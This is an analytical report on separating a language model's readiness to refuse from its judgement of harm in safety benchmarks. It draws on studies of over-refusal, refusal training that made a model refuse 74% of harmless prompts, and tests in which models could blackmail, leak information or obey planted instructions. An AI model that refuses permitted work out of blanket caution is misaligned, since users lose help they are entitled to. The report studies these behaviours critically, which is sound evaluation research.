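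A tester could likewise use harmless requests to estimate a model's caution and then adjust its score on an honesty test. This assumes that the model's readiness to refuse has the same effect on both tests, and Rorer challenged this kind of assumption about people. In Deniz and colleagues' data, the habit of refusing carried over to factual questions, but refusals there were so rare that assuming an equal effect would overcorrect the factual scores.

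### The number of independent models

Psychologists developed these methods for surveys with hundreds or thousands of respondents. Billiet and McClendon used 986, and the smallest sample in de la Fuente and Abad's simulation was 200. With 200 respondents, the random-intercept model's typical error in the correlation between content factors was 0.059, about twice the error with 1,000. The studies of language models are smaller. The released *OR-Bench* replies come from 26 models, and the *Do-Not-Answer* data that Stanford AIMS Lab hosts come from six. All 938 prompts in the hosted data call for refusal.

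The 134 models in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study come closest to an adequate number, although many belong to the same families. This matters mainly because a developer's policy on refusals may affect all its models at once. If a collection came from 15 developers and only the differences between developers mattered, a partial correlation of 0.26 would have a 95% interval from about −0.31 to 0.70. An analyst can check for developer effects by averaging the models within each family, or by leaving out one developer at a time. Exact duplicates are a smaller problem, because short tests of 40 items failed to tell apart only 41 of the 8,911 possible pairs of models. Of those 41 pairs, 24 were versions or sizes from the same vendor.

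Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used exploratory factor analysis, without a separate style factor or a multitrait-multimethod matrix. They say that serious safety claims need the kinds of validation evidence required in psychometrics, and that the field has barely begun to collect it. Researchers could use their published responses to fit a style factor to refusals of harmful and harmless requests.

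## Changing a model's caution by experiment

An experimenter can test whether caution causes a high score by making a single model more or less cautious and seeing which scores change. If added caution raises the model's harmlessness score but doesn't change its honesty score, caution can't explain why the two scores correlate across models. Statistical adjustment can't show that caution caused a high score, because models that differ in caution also differ in size, training data and their developers' priorities.

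### Giving the same requests under different instructions

Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under 72 system prompts, which fall into eight families according to what they prioritise. "Answer" prompts tell the model to help directly, and "Refuse" prompts tell it to put preventing harm first. The other six families tell the model to clarify unclear requests, rely on evidence, follow higher-ranking instructions, distrust quoted text, offer safe alternatives, or treat harmful text as material to analyse.

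Each family of prompts has three levels of clarity, with three wordings at each level. A vague prompt gives only the priority ("Be safety-first when responding"), an explicit one adds when the priority applies, and the most detailed one also includes instructions for doubtful cases.

Ten open models answered 600 unsafe requests from HarmBench and XSTest, plus the 250 safe requests from XSTest. The other three models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered only 28 to 30 XSTest requests because of the cost. For each model, family and level of clarity, Gupta and Tanwisuth calculated the sensitivity d′ and the refusal threshold c.

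| What varied | Effect on sensitivity (partial η²) | Effect on threshold (partial η²) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity | 0.014 | 0.188 |

Partial η² is the variation due to one factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. It leaves out variation explained by the other factors.

The average threshold for refusing was lowest under "Refuse" prompts (0.302) and highest under "Answer" prompts (0.553), and all 13 models refused more readily under "Refuse". At these thresholds, a model with a sensitivity (d′) of 2.4 would refuse 82% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones under "Refuse", and 74% and 4% under "Answer". Clearer prompts also lowered the threshold, from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.363 for the most detailed, while average sensitivity stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

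Sensitivity (d′) differed somewhat between families, averaging 2.46 under "Answer" prompts and 2.25 under "Evidence" prompts. Because z(H) changes by only half of any change in d′, this difference moves z(H) by about 0.1, compared with 0.25 for the difference in threshold.

The differences in d′ also varied in direction from model to model. The statistical analysis assumes that a prompt has the same effect on every model, so a prompt that improved one model's judgement and worsened another's would appear to have little effect. The evidence that prompts leave sensitivity mostly unchanged is therefore stronger for the average across models than for any particular model.

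These shifts are small compared with the differences between models. The published test statistics imply that thresholds have a standard deviation of about 0.5 across the 13 models, so switching from "Answer" to "Refuse" moves a model by about half a standard deviation. Prompt family accounts for about 2% of the total variation in threshold, and the model for about 91%. The experiment shows that caution can change while judgement stays roughly the same, but not that the differences between models arose in this way.

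### What counted as a refusal

The judge was a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which received each reply without the request or the system prompt. This prevented bias toward the behaviour that a prompt was meant to produce, but it also made some replies hard to classify.

One human rater labelled 105 replies from the three frontier models and agreed with the automated labels on 69% of them. Most disagreements concerned "safe help", in which a reply limits what it gives and offers an alternative. The automated labels matched the rater on only 5 of 27 such replies. The published counts imply 87% to 90% agreement on whether a reply was a refusal. Nobody checked the labels in this way for the ten open models, which supplied most of the data.

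Only replies labelled as refusals count towards d′ and c. Clarifying questions and offers of safe help count as not refusing. "Clarify" prompts raised the share of clarifying replies from 32% to 47%, so a model can hold back more often in ways that its measured threshold doesn't capture. The threshold measures readiness to refuse, which is one part of blanket caution, and misses much of the hedging and abstaining.

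The prompts don't call for blanket caution either. The three most detailed "Refuse" prompts tell the model to keep discussing or analysing sensitive material where that is safe, and one also tells it not to over-refuse. The matching "Answer" prompts tell it to hold back when a request is unsafe. These qualifications probably reduced the difference between the families.

The small frontier samples weaken comparisons between models more than they weaken the main result. When Gupta and Tanwisuth repeated the analysis without the frontier models, prompt family still had a larger effect on threshold (0.360) than on sensitivity (0.063). With all 13 models on the same 28 requests, the effects were 0.215 and 0.060. But only 8 of those requests were unsafe, far too few to estimate a hit rate precisely, so the d′ values of 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.14 for GPT-6 Astra don't reliably show which of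 the two is better.

### Asking for as much caution as possible

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried a stronger instruction, using system prompts that told models to behave with maximum caution. They compared each model's replies to 196 HarmBench requests under these prompts with its usual replies. Across 31 runs and three framings of the instruction, estimated refusal ability rose by a median of 1.69 logits and by as much as 3.94.

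In the item response model, a rise of 1.69 in a model's level adds 1.69 times an item's slope to the logit of passing that item. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing, so a 50% chance has a logit of 0. After this rise, a model that used to refuse a HarmBench request half the time would refuse it 84% of the time if the request's slope is 1, and 97% of the time if the slope is 2.

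The scale's units correspond roughly to standard deviations across the models in the study, so a shift of 1.69 would take an average model past about 95% of the others if their levels follow a normal distribution. An instruction of a sentence or two can thus move a model from the middle of a HarmBench ranking nearly to one end. Relative to the spread of models, this shift is also much larger than the one between "Answer" and "Refuse" prompts.

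Because HarmBench contains only harmful requests, its score would rise whether the models refused more requests of every kind or paid closer attention to harm. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues didn't run the other seven benchmarks with the same prompts. OR-Bench-Hard could have distinguished the two explanations, and TruthfulQA would have shown whether the caution extended to factual questions. The prompts also told the models that they were being evaluated, which might increase refusals by itself, and the study doesn't describe a test of that statement alone.

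### Training on refusals alone

A system prompt doesn't change a model's weights. Developers set a model's usual level of caution largely through training, and *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) shows how far training on one subject can shift it. The researchers wanted the model Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation and propaganda while still answering factual questions about politics, so they trained it on about 40,000 harmful political prompts, each paired with a refusal.

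| Measure | Before | After refusal-only training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful political requests refused | 9.5% | 84.8% |
| Unsafe replies on three general tests of harm | 26.3% | 0.14% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 2% | 74% |

The general tests were HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak. Training on political prompts alone almost eliminated unsafe replies on all three, so a tester who used only harmful requests would have reported a large gain in safety. But if we average the share of safe replies to harmful requests with the share of harmless prompts answered, the score falls from 86% to 63%.

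If every safe reply to a harmful request is counted as a refusal, the rates imply that d′ fell from about 2.7 to 2.3 and the threshold, c, from about 0.7 to −1.8, so nearly all of the change was in the threshold. These figures are approximate because some safe replies weren't refusals and because the rate for harmful requests ended so close to its limit.

This is direct evidence that a readiness to refuse can spread from one subject to others and raise safety scores on those subjects. It doesn't show that the model became more cautious about all requests, because the harmless XSTest prompts all sound dangerous and the study didn't report how often the model refused plain requests about algebra or cooking.

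### Adding harmless examples

The mix of training examples affects how often a model refuses harmless prompts. López-Ávila and colleagues added about 5,000 harmless prompts from a general data set to one version of the training data. Qwen3-8B refused 15.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts when trained on the data set's original answers, which came from another model, and 5.2% when trained on answers it had written itself and a second model had checked. Unsafe replies rose modestly.

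They also wrote harmless prompts that lie close to the harmful ones. In one pair from the evaluation, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in the country's 2020 refugee policy, and the harmful one asks the model to argue that its enforcement was malicious and deserves condemnation. The researchers tested the model on 1,539 such pairs that they had kept out of training:

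| Training data | Harmful side refused | Harmless side refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without neighbouring harmless prompts | 91.9% | 32.9% | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| With them | 87.7% | 4.2% | 2.9 | 0.3 |

The last two columns are calculated from the refusal rates. The model became slightly less likely to refuse harmful requests, so a test using only those requests would show a lower score, but it became much better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Training on refusals had mainly moved the model's threshold for refusing, whereas adding these prompts changed both the threshold and how well the model distinguished the two kinds of request.

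When the researchers added a checked version of the harmless prompts to a different training mix, refusals on the harmless side of the pairs fell by 48 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 53 for a second model, but XSTest refusals and general harmfulness hardly changed. In these experiments, readiness to refuse carried over widely, but the ability to make a particular distinction between harmful and harmless prompts did not. If this held for training in general, differences in models' refusal thresholds would contribute more to correlations between test scores than differences in their sensitivities.

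It is too early to draw firm conclusions from these experiments, which cover one topic and mostly one small model, and compare only two random seeds. XSTest refusal rates differed by up to 8 points between seeds, which is small compared with the jump from 2% to 74% but similar to some of the differences between training mixes. What counts as harmful political persuasion is also a policy choice, as López-Ávila and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who considers criticism of a border agency legitimate would label that pair differently and get a different d′.

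### Why the two kinds of refusal rise together

Lu and colleagues, who found that refusals of harmful and harmful-sounding prompts rise together in training, offer an explanation. Training a model to refuse a prompt x also changes its chance of refusing another prompt x′, by an amount roughly proportional to a similarity K:

change in the chance of refusing x′ ∝ K(x′, x)

K is large for two prompts when the same changes to the model's weights affect its replies to both. In samples of 25 prompts of each kind, Lu and colleagues estimated that K was high between harmful prompts and harmless ones that sounded harmful. Ordinary refusal training barely changed it.

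They therefore added a stage before refusal training. It uses 500 harmful prompts and the 250 harmless ones from XSTest, and pushes the model's internal activations for the two groups apart. Because XSTest supplied the training prompts, OR-Bench gives a fairer test of the result:

| Model | Harmless prompts answered, standard training | Harmless prompts answered, with added stage | Safe replies to harmful prompts, standard training | Safe replies to harmful prompts, with added stage |
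|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 83% | 72% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 71% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% | 85% | 93% | 91% |

If we again treat safe replies as refusals, d′ rises by about 0.7 to 0.9 in all three models. Simply mixing the XSTest prompts into the refusal training helped less. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 53% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, and Llama-3-8B did no better than with standard training.

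The added stage had drawbacks. A model acting as judge rated its replies better than those from standard training only about 46% of the time for the two larger models, and scores on a general knowledge test fell by one or two points. A method that edits activations directly also reached 71% on Qwen2.5-7B, but its replies were worse.

Both training studies suggest that refusals of harmful and harmless requests rise together by default, but that developers can weaken this link. This helps explain why correlations across models conflict. If developers differ mainly in how much ordinary refusal training they use, models that refuse more harmful requests will also refuse more harmless ones, but the correlation will be weak or even negative if the main difference is how carefully developers teach models to tell the two apart. Neither study examined how developers trained the models in the published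 comparisons.

### Refusal and judged harm inside a model

Signal detection theory separates the impression of harm from the decision to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), a study of models' internal activity, supports this division. It reports that models represent a request's harmfulness separately from whether to refuse it, so a model may refuse a request it doesn't represent as harmful, or answer one it does. A change in how often a model refuses therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its assessment of harm has changed.

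Blanket caution in the wider sense also requires some connection between refusing harmful requests and declining for other reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared safety refusals with refusals made because the model lacked an ability or the request lacked information. Each kind had its own internal representation, and refusals for safety or content policy resembled one another more than they resembled the rest. But when the researchers used these representations to change the models' behaviour, all produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The paper attributes this to a core shared by the different kinds of refusal, with further components that shape how the model refuses.

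We would expect a shared core if a single habit could raise scores on both harmlessness and abstention tests. But finding one shows only that an intervention can change both kinds of refusal together. Released models might still differ mostly in the components specific to each kind.

Caution can also shift in tasks that don't involve refusal. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a model that reads images assessed hazards by deciding whether damaged buildings belonged in a category called "Red". Changing the model's internal state shifted its decision threshold. Simply labeling more buildings "Red" can raise accuracy if many of them belong in that category, so the paper warns against judging by accuracy alone.

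### Combining experiments with differences between models

An experiment on one model measures how caution affects a score, but a correlation across models also depends on how much the models differ in caution. The decisive experiment would measure both by setting several levels of caution in each of many models and giving the same tests of harmlessness, honesty and robustness at every level.

Let b₁ and b₂ be the changes in two scores when caution rises by one unit within a model. Let s_C be the standard deviation of caution across models under normal conditions, and s₁ and s₂ those of the scores. If caution is unrelated to the dispositions, it contributes this much to the correlation between the scores:

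(b₁s_C/s₁) × (b₂s_C/s₂)

Each bracketed term is a loading on caution. The researcher has now estimated these loadings by experiment instead of inferring them from the correlations. The numbers in the next table are invented, with caution measured as a fall in the refusal threshold and s_C set to 0.5.

| Test | Points gained per unit of caution | Standard deviation across models | Loading on caution |
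|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 12 | 10 | 0.60 |
| Honesty | 4 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Robustness | 18 | 12 | 0.75 |

Caution would contribute 0.45 to the correlation between harmlessness and robustness, and 0.15 to the correlation between harmlessness and honesty. If the second correlation were 0.50, something other than caution would have to account for the remaining 0.35. A negative slope for honesty would mean that caution was making the correlation between harmlessness and honesty lower than it would otherwise be.

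The calculation assumes that caution from an instruction has the same effects as caution from training. A researcher could check this by raising caution both ways and comparing the slopes. The slopes may also differ between models or flatten as scores approach their limits, so the design needs several levels of caution, including some below normal. Experiments on caution also can't show how much the dispositions rise with caution across models.

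Each model also needs a control prompt that is equally long but says nothing about caution, and no prompt should mention an evaluation. Separate two-sided tests should confirm that the threshold moved while sensitivity stayed roughly constant. The items should include plain, harmless requests to show whether the added caution is blanket. For tests outside refusal, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* offers a useful method. It scores each question by how strongly the evidence favours acting. The researcher can then plot how often a model acts against that score and read the threshold and sensitivity from the curve.

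Many of the materials for such an experiment already exist. Gupta and Tanwisuth have published prompts that move the threshold, along with their effects on 13 models, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have scores for up to 192 models from which to estimate the spread. There is much less evidence linking caution to honesty. The clearest case is still the "helpful" prompt that raised GPT-3's truth score on TruthfulQA. No published experiment appears to have varied caution on MASK, where prompts pressure the model to lie.

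For robustness, Gupta and Tanwisuth collected replies to 2,520 items from IHEval, which tests how models handle conflicting instructions, including instructions planted in text that models should treat only as data. But the judge labeled the replies without the original instructions, so its labels can't show whether a model handled the conflict correctly. Someone could rescore the saved replies with those instructions included.

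No study has yet given all three kinds of test to the same models under the same changes in caution. Such a study needn't be very large, since thirteen models, five levels of caution and 3,000 items would require 195,000 replies, about 8% of the number that Gupta and Tanwisuth analysed.

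## Deciding whether caution is measurement error or part of safety

Adjusting safety scores for caution treats caution as measurement error, but it may be part of safety. Suppose a user asks an agent to let Alice Smith into a building for a delivery, and the agent can't tell which Alice Smith the user means. If it stops and asks, it avoids letting in a stranger. If it stops because it is cautious, then adjusting its score for caution removes some of the safety that the score should measure.

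### When stopping prevents harm

The best evidence for this objection comes from an experiment on quitting tasks. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks involving tools such as bank accounts, health records and smart locks. The requests were harmless but left out important details. One version of the instructions didn't mention quitting, one allowed it, and one required it in four situations, for example when the agent couldn't rule out bad consequences. Another model rated safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

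Permission to quit raised safety by 0.17 on average. The requirement raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The table shows five of the models under the requirement. The fourth column gives the result of the earlier formula for blanket refusal, q(v − s), assuming that an agent that quits before acting gets the full 3 points for safety.

| Model | Tasks quit | Change in safety | Change expected from quitting at random | Change in helpfulness |
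|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | +1.22 | +1.44 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | +0.97 | +1.21 | −0.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | +0.29 | +0.40 | +0.06 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | +0.33 | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | −0.04 | 0 | +0.03 |

Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained less than they would have by quitting the same share of tasks at random, perhaps because they sometimes took a risky step before quitting. Only GPT-5's gain suggests that it chose well when to quit, or acted more carefully on the tasks it finished. All 144 tasks were risky, so the experiment couldn't penalise an agent for abandoning a safe one.

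The small loss of helpfulness is also weaker evidence than it looks. If every task that Claude 4 Sonnet quit had scored 0 for helpfulness, the other tasks would have needed to average 3.7 on a scale with a maximum of 3. The judge must therefore have given some credit for quitting, or for work done beforehand.

The experiment shows that a readiness to stop can prevent harm where risks are common, but stopping because information is missing is not blanket caution. A model that declines at random also prevents some harm, as switching it off would, but we can't tell from its refusals whether it recognises harm or whether it lies when it does answer. In the data from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness.

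Many cautious models fall between these cases, because they respond to signs of harm but refuse even when those signs are weak. Whether that is a fault depends on how bad it is to refuse a harmless request compared with answering a harmful one.

### The threshold that minimises cost

Signal detection theory gives the best refusal threshold once someone has put a price on both errors. A model should refuse when answering has the higher expected cost. The two costs are equal when the model's impression of a request is β times as likely to come from a harmful request as from a harmless one, where

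β = (odds that a request is harmless) × (cost of a false refusal / cost of helping with harm)

If perceived harm varies equally in both groups, the logarithm of that likelihood ratio is d′ times the distance from the midpoint between the two means. The best threshold is therefore

c = ln(β) / d′

This example uses a model with a d′ of 2 and assumes that 1% of requests are harmful, so the odds that a request is harmless are 99 to 1. If helping with a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as a false refusal, β is 0.099 and c is −1.16. If it is only 10 times as bad, β is 9.9 and c is +1.15. The next table gives the total loss over 10,000 requests, counting each false refusal as 1.

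| Policy | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Total if helping with harm costs 1,000 | Total if it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = −1.16 | 98% | 56% | 7,100 | 5,600 |
| c = +1.15 | 44% | 1.6% | 56,000 | 720 |
| Refuse everything | 100% | 100% | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Answer everything | 0% | 0% | 100,000 | 1,000 |

Each threshold produces about eight times as much loss as the other in the setting it doesn't suit. A model that refuses more than half of all harmless requests might suit a service that handles questions about pathogens but be absurd for one that helps with homework. The frequency of harmful requests matters as much as the loss from helping with them. If only one request in 10,000 is harmful, the best threshold is +1.15 even when helping with a harmful request carries a loss of 1,000.

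Better judgement still helps when the stakes are high. Raising d′ from 2 to 3 and resetting the threshold would cut the total in that setting from 7,100 to about 3,500.

The formula needs numbers for how bad each outcome is, which nobody has agreed on, and a single threshold is too crude if some harms are much worse than others. A sensible agent would stop more readily before sending a payment than before writing a summary. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested refused 63% of the time when the task would change something and 62% when it only involved reading, so their caution doesn't seem to depend on the stakes.

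Caution is therefore part of safety when deciding whether to use a model for a particular job, because the threshold affects how much harm the model will do there. The same threshold distorts the score when testing whether the model recognises harm or tells the truth.

### Scoring tendencies against an ideal range

Another proposal is to specify how much caution each item calls for, rather than treating more caution as better. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, illustrate this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance of $30 has the highest expected value, at $15. An overly cautious model fails the item by taking the certain $10, and a reckless model fails it by taking the 1% chance of $500.

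They give each item an ideal range from l to u. A model whose tendency has the level θ passes the item with probability

P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

The first logistic term falls when the model has too little of the tendency, and the second falls when it has too much. A scales the curve so that it peaks at 1 in the middle of the range. The slope a is larger for narrow ranges, to keep the probability near 50% at the limits. With a range from −1 to +1 and a starting slope of 1, a model passes every time at θ = 0, 57% of the time at θ = 1 and 7% of the time at θ = 2.

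If u is infinite, the second term disappears and the formula becomes the ordinary item response model, in which more of the trait is always better. A test made only of harmful requests scores readiness to refuse this way.

One of their four scales comes close to blanket caution. It runs from −3, for a model that withholds answers, to +3, for one that makes confident claims about things it doesn't know. They wrote rubrics for the levels, had GPT-4.1 assign ranges to about 250 easy multiple-choice questions, and used system prompts to steer 12 models toward seven levels. The estimated levels followed the prompts closely, with correlations of at least 0.89 for 11 of the models. This is fairly weak support for the scale, because the prompts, rubrics and questions all describe the same scale. Without these prompts, the models' levels ranged only from −0.71 to +0.64.

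As a harder test, the researchers checked whether the ranges help predict success on other questions. They trained classifiers to predict which of 360 questions with accompanying texts a model would get right. Half of the questions were unanswerable from the text. The researchers measured AUROC, the chance that a classifier rates a random success above a random failure. Classifiers given ratings of each question's demands on 18 abilities averaged about 0.68. Adding the ratings for withholding and pronouncing raised the average by less than 0.02.

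On six existing benchmarks, adding ratings for three tendencies raised AUROC by 0.019 when the classifier had not seen the benchmark, with gains for 10 of 12 models. When it had seen questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, indistinguishable from zero. Since the ratings describe questions, these results support the idea that questions differ in how much caution they call for, but are less informative about how much models differ.

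The level θ also can't replace d′. Suppose half of the items have a range from −3 to 0 and half from 0 to +3. A model that passes them all gets θ = 0, and so does one that passes a random half of each kind. Like c, θ measures which way a model leans, so a tester also needs the pass rate to judge how good the model's judgement is. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues acknowledge that a second parameter for each model might be useful.

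Much also depends on who sets the ranges. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to 28 tendencies and 8,376 items. GPT-4o wrote each item for an intended range, and GPT-5.1 then judged the item's range without seeing the intended one. The two ranges matched exactly for 30.5% of the items and were within one level at both ends for 83.2%. Many of the intended ranges differ from one another by only one level, so the 83.2% figure is weak evidence that any individual item has its intended range. The battery has not yet produced scores for any model.

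Raters could agree perfectly on a range and still be wrong. The right amount of caution on a medical question depends on the same trade-off as the refusal threshold. Ideal-range scoring at least records the raters' judgement for each item, so others can dispute it.

### Whether caution predicts conduct elsewhere

Caution would be more than an artefact of scoring if it predicted good conduct on tests where refusing does not raise the score. A researcher could measure over-refusal on one set of prompts, then check whether the more cautious models also make better choices when they cannot refuse, or use tools more safely when they do use them.

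Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, come closest to this. They measured over-refusal with XSTest's harmless prompts and compared it with scores from three other tests for models released in 2024 and 2025, adjusting for general knowledge. The first, AgentHarm, measures how much of each harmful task an agent completes. The second puts models in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone or leak information. In the third, R-Judge, a model labels records of other agents' actions as safe or unsafe.

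| Score | Credit for declining | Rank correlation with over-refusal | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, harmful tasks not completed | Full | −0.01 | 17 |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Full, since doing nothing is safe | +0.11 | 19 |
| R-Judge, harmless records labelled safe | None, since the model must choose | +0.15 | 18 |

All three results are null. Any general habit of declining would raise the first two scores, so even an artefact should have produced a positive correlation there. On R-Judge, a suspicious model should label more harmless records unsafe, which would make the correlation negative.

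However, the samples are too small to rule out a moderate effect. The 95% interval around the AgentHarm figure runs from about −0.5 to 0.5. The models also varied little in how often they refused harmless prompts, since only Claude 3 Haiku (60%) and o3-mini (30%) refused more than 15% of them.

Refusing the harmful XSTest prompts correlated more strongly with avoiding blackmail and leaks, at +0.47 (p = 0.052). If this holds up in a larger sample, it would suggest that declining harmful requests predicts conduct elsewhere and that over-refusal doesn't. The result is tentative because every model refused at least 83% of the harmful prompts.

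Tool use offers a more direct comparison. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five models 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, first as plain chat and then with tools available. Fixed rules flagged unsafe tool calls, such as a transfer without the required approval. The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after refusing in chat | Unsafe call after not refusing in chat |
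|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that refusals in chat are a poor guide to safe tool use, which seems right for comparing models. Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B refuse about equally often in chat, but Qwen makes nearly twice as many unsafe calls. Refusals are still somewhat informative within each model, since all five models were 4 to 25 percentage points less likely to make an unsafe call on requests they had refused in chat.

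Command-R-7B has the lowest rate of unsafe calls largely because it seldom uses tools. It made a call on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools on just 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Dividing unsafe calls by all requests makes a model look safer when it doesn't act. Dividing by the calls the model made removes this effect, and on that measure Command-R was the worst of the five models.

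Other evidence on tools is mixed. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models keep much of their information about harm when tools are present but apply a different threshold, and that much of the change appears as soon as the tool is available. In a small pilot, *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that training models on written refusals sometimes also made them withhold harmful tool calls, without affecting the harmless behaviour tested. The training didn't transfer cleanly to every model, and each result comes from a single training run.

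None of this establishes that general caution is a protective trait. A proper test would require many more models with widely varying rates of over-refusal, and outcomes that a model can't improve by doing nothing.

### Choosing what to report

A tester can't know how much needless refusals and harmful answers matter to each reader, but can publish what readers need to weigh them. At a minimum, that means reporting the refusal rate on harmless requests beside every safety score. In *RSI Arena* (2026), which compares models that AI agents trained, the model with the lowest risk score refused 22.8% of harmless prompts, while a standard model from NVIDIA refused 2.4%. The Qwen 3.5 models that Deniz and colleagues tested responded safely to 98–99% of harmful prompts but answered only 78–84% of harmless ones.

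With both rates, a reader can work out when the more cautious of two models is the better choice. It is better if helping with harm costs more than

(odds that a request is harmless) × (extra harmless requests refused / extra harmful requests refused)

times as much as a false refusal. In the report's opening example, the more cautious model refused 2 more of the 100 harmful requests and 57 more of the 100 harmless ones. If 1% of requests are harmful, the break-even point is 99 × 57/2, or about 2,800. Below that, the less cautious model is better.

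Any total that combines error rates on harmful and harmless requests depends on a judgement about how bad each error is, whether or not the tester states it. If 1% of real requests are harmful, weighting the two rates equally treats helping with a harmful request as 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Testers who publish a total should therefore state the weights and the share of harmful requests they assume.

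| What the tester reports | What a reader can infer | What a reader can't infer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful requests only | How often the model refuses these requests | Whether it recognises harm |
| Refusal rates for both kinds of request | Which errors it makes, and which model suits given costs | Why it makes them |
| d′ and c | Whether models differ in judgement or readiness to refuse on this test | Whether its judgement is better than another model's on a different test |
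| Total with stated weights | Which model is better under those weights | Which is better elsewhere |
| Position relative to an ideal range | Whether it leans towards too much or too little caution | How well it tells cases apart |
| Average of several safety tests | How it ranks on that mixture of tests | Whether it has a general safety trait |

Stewart and colleagues accept that an average may be enough for ranking models overall, but argue that researchers must justify interpreting a score as a single attribute before they compare models on that attribute. Harmlessness, honesty and robustness should therefore have separate scores, each with its own check for caution.

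Publishing the score of a model that gives the same reply to everything also helps. R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Wang and colleagues calculated that always answering "unsafe" would score 0.690, and five of the 21 real models scored lower than that. They recommend reporting the counts behind such scores so that readers can see the errors on harmless records.

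Anyone who reports a correlation between safety scores should also say which models were tested, because the result can depend on them. Among the first seven models that Wang and colleagues tested, those that were safer on AgentHarm tended to label fewer harmless records correctly on R-Judge (a correlation of −0.64). Caution seemed to be making the safer models flag harmless records as unsafe. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. In a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18, the correlation was at least 0.5 in one direction or the other.
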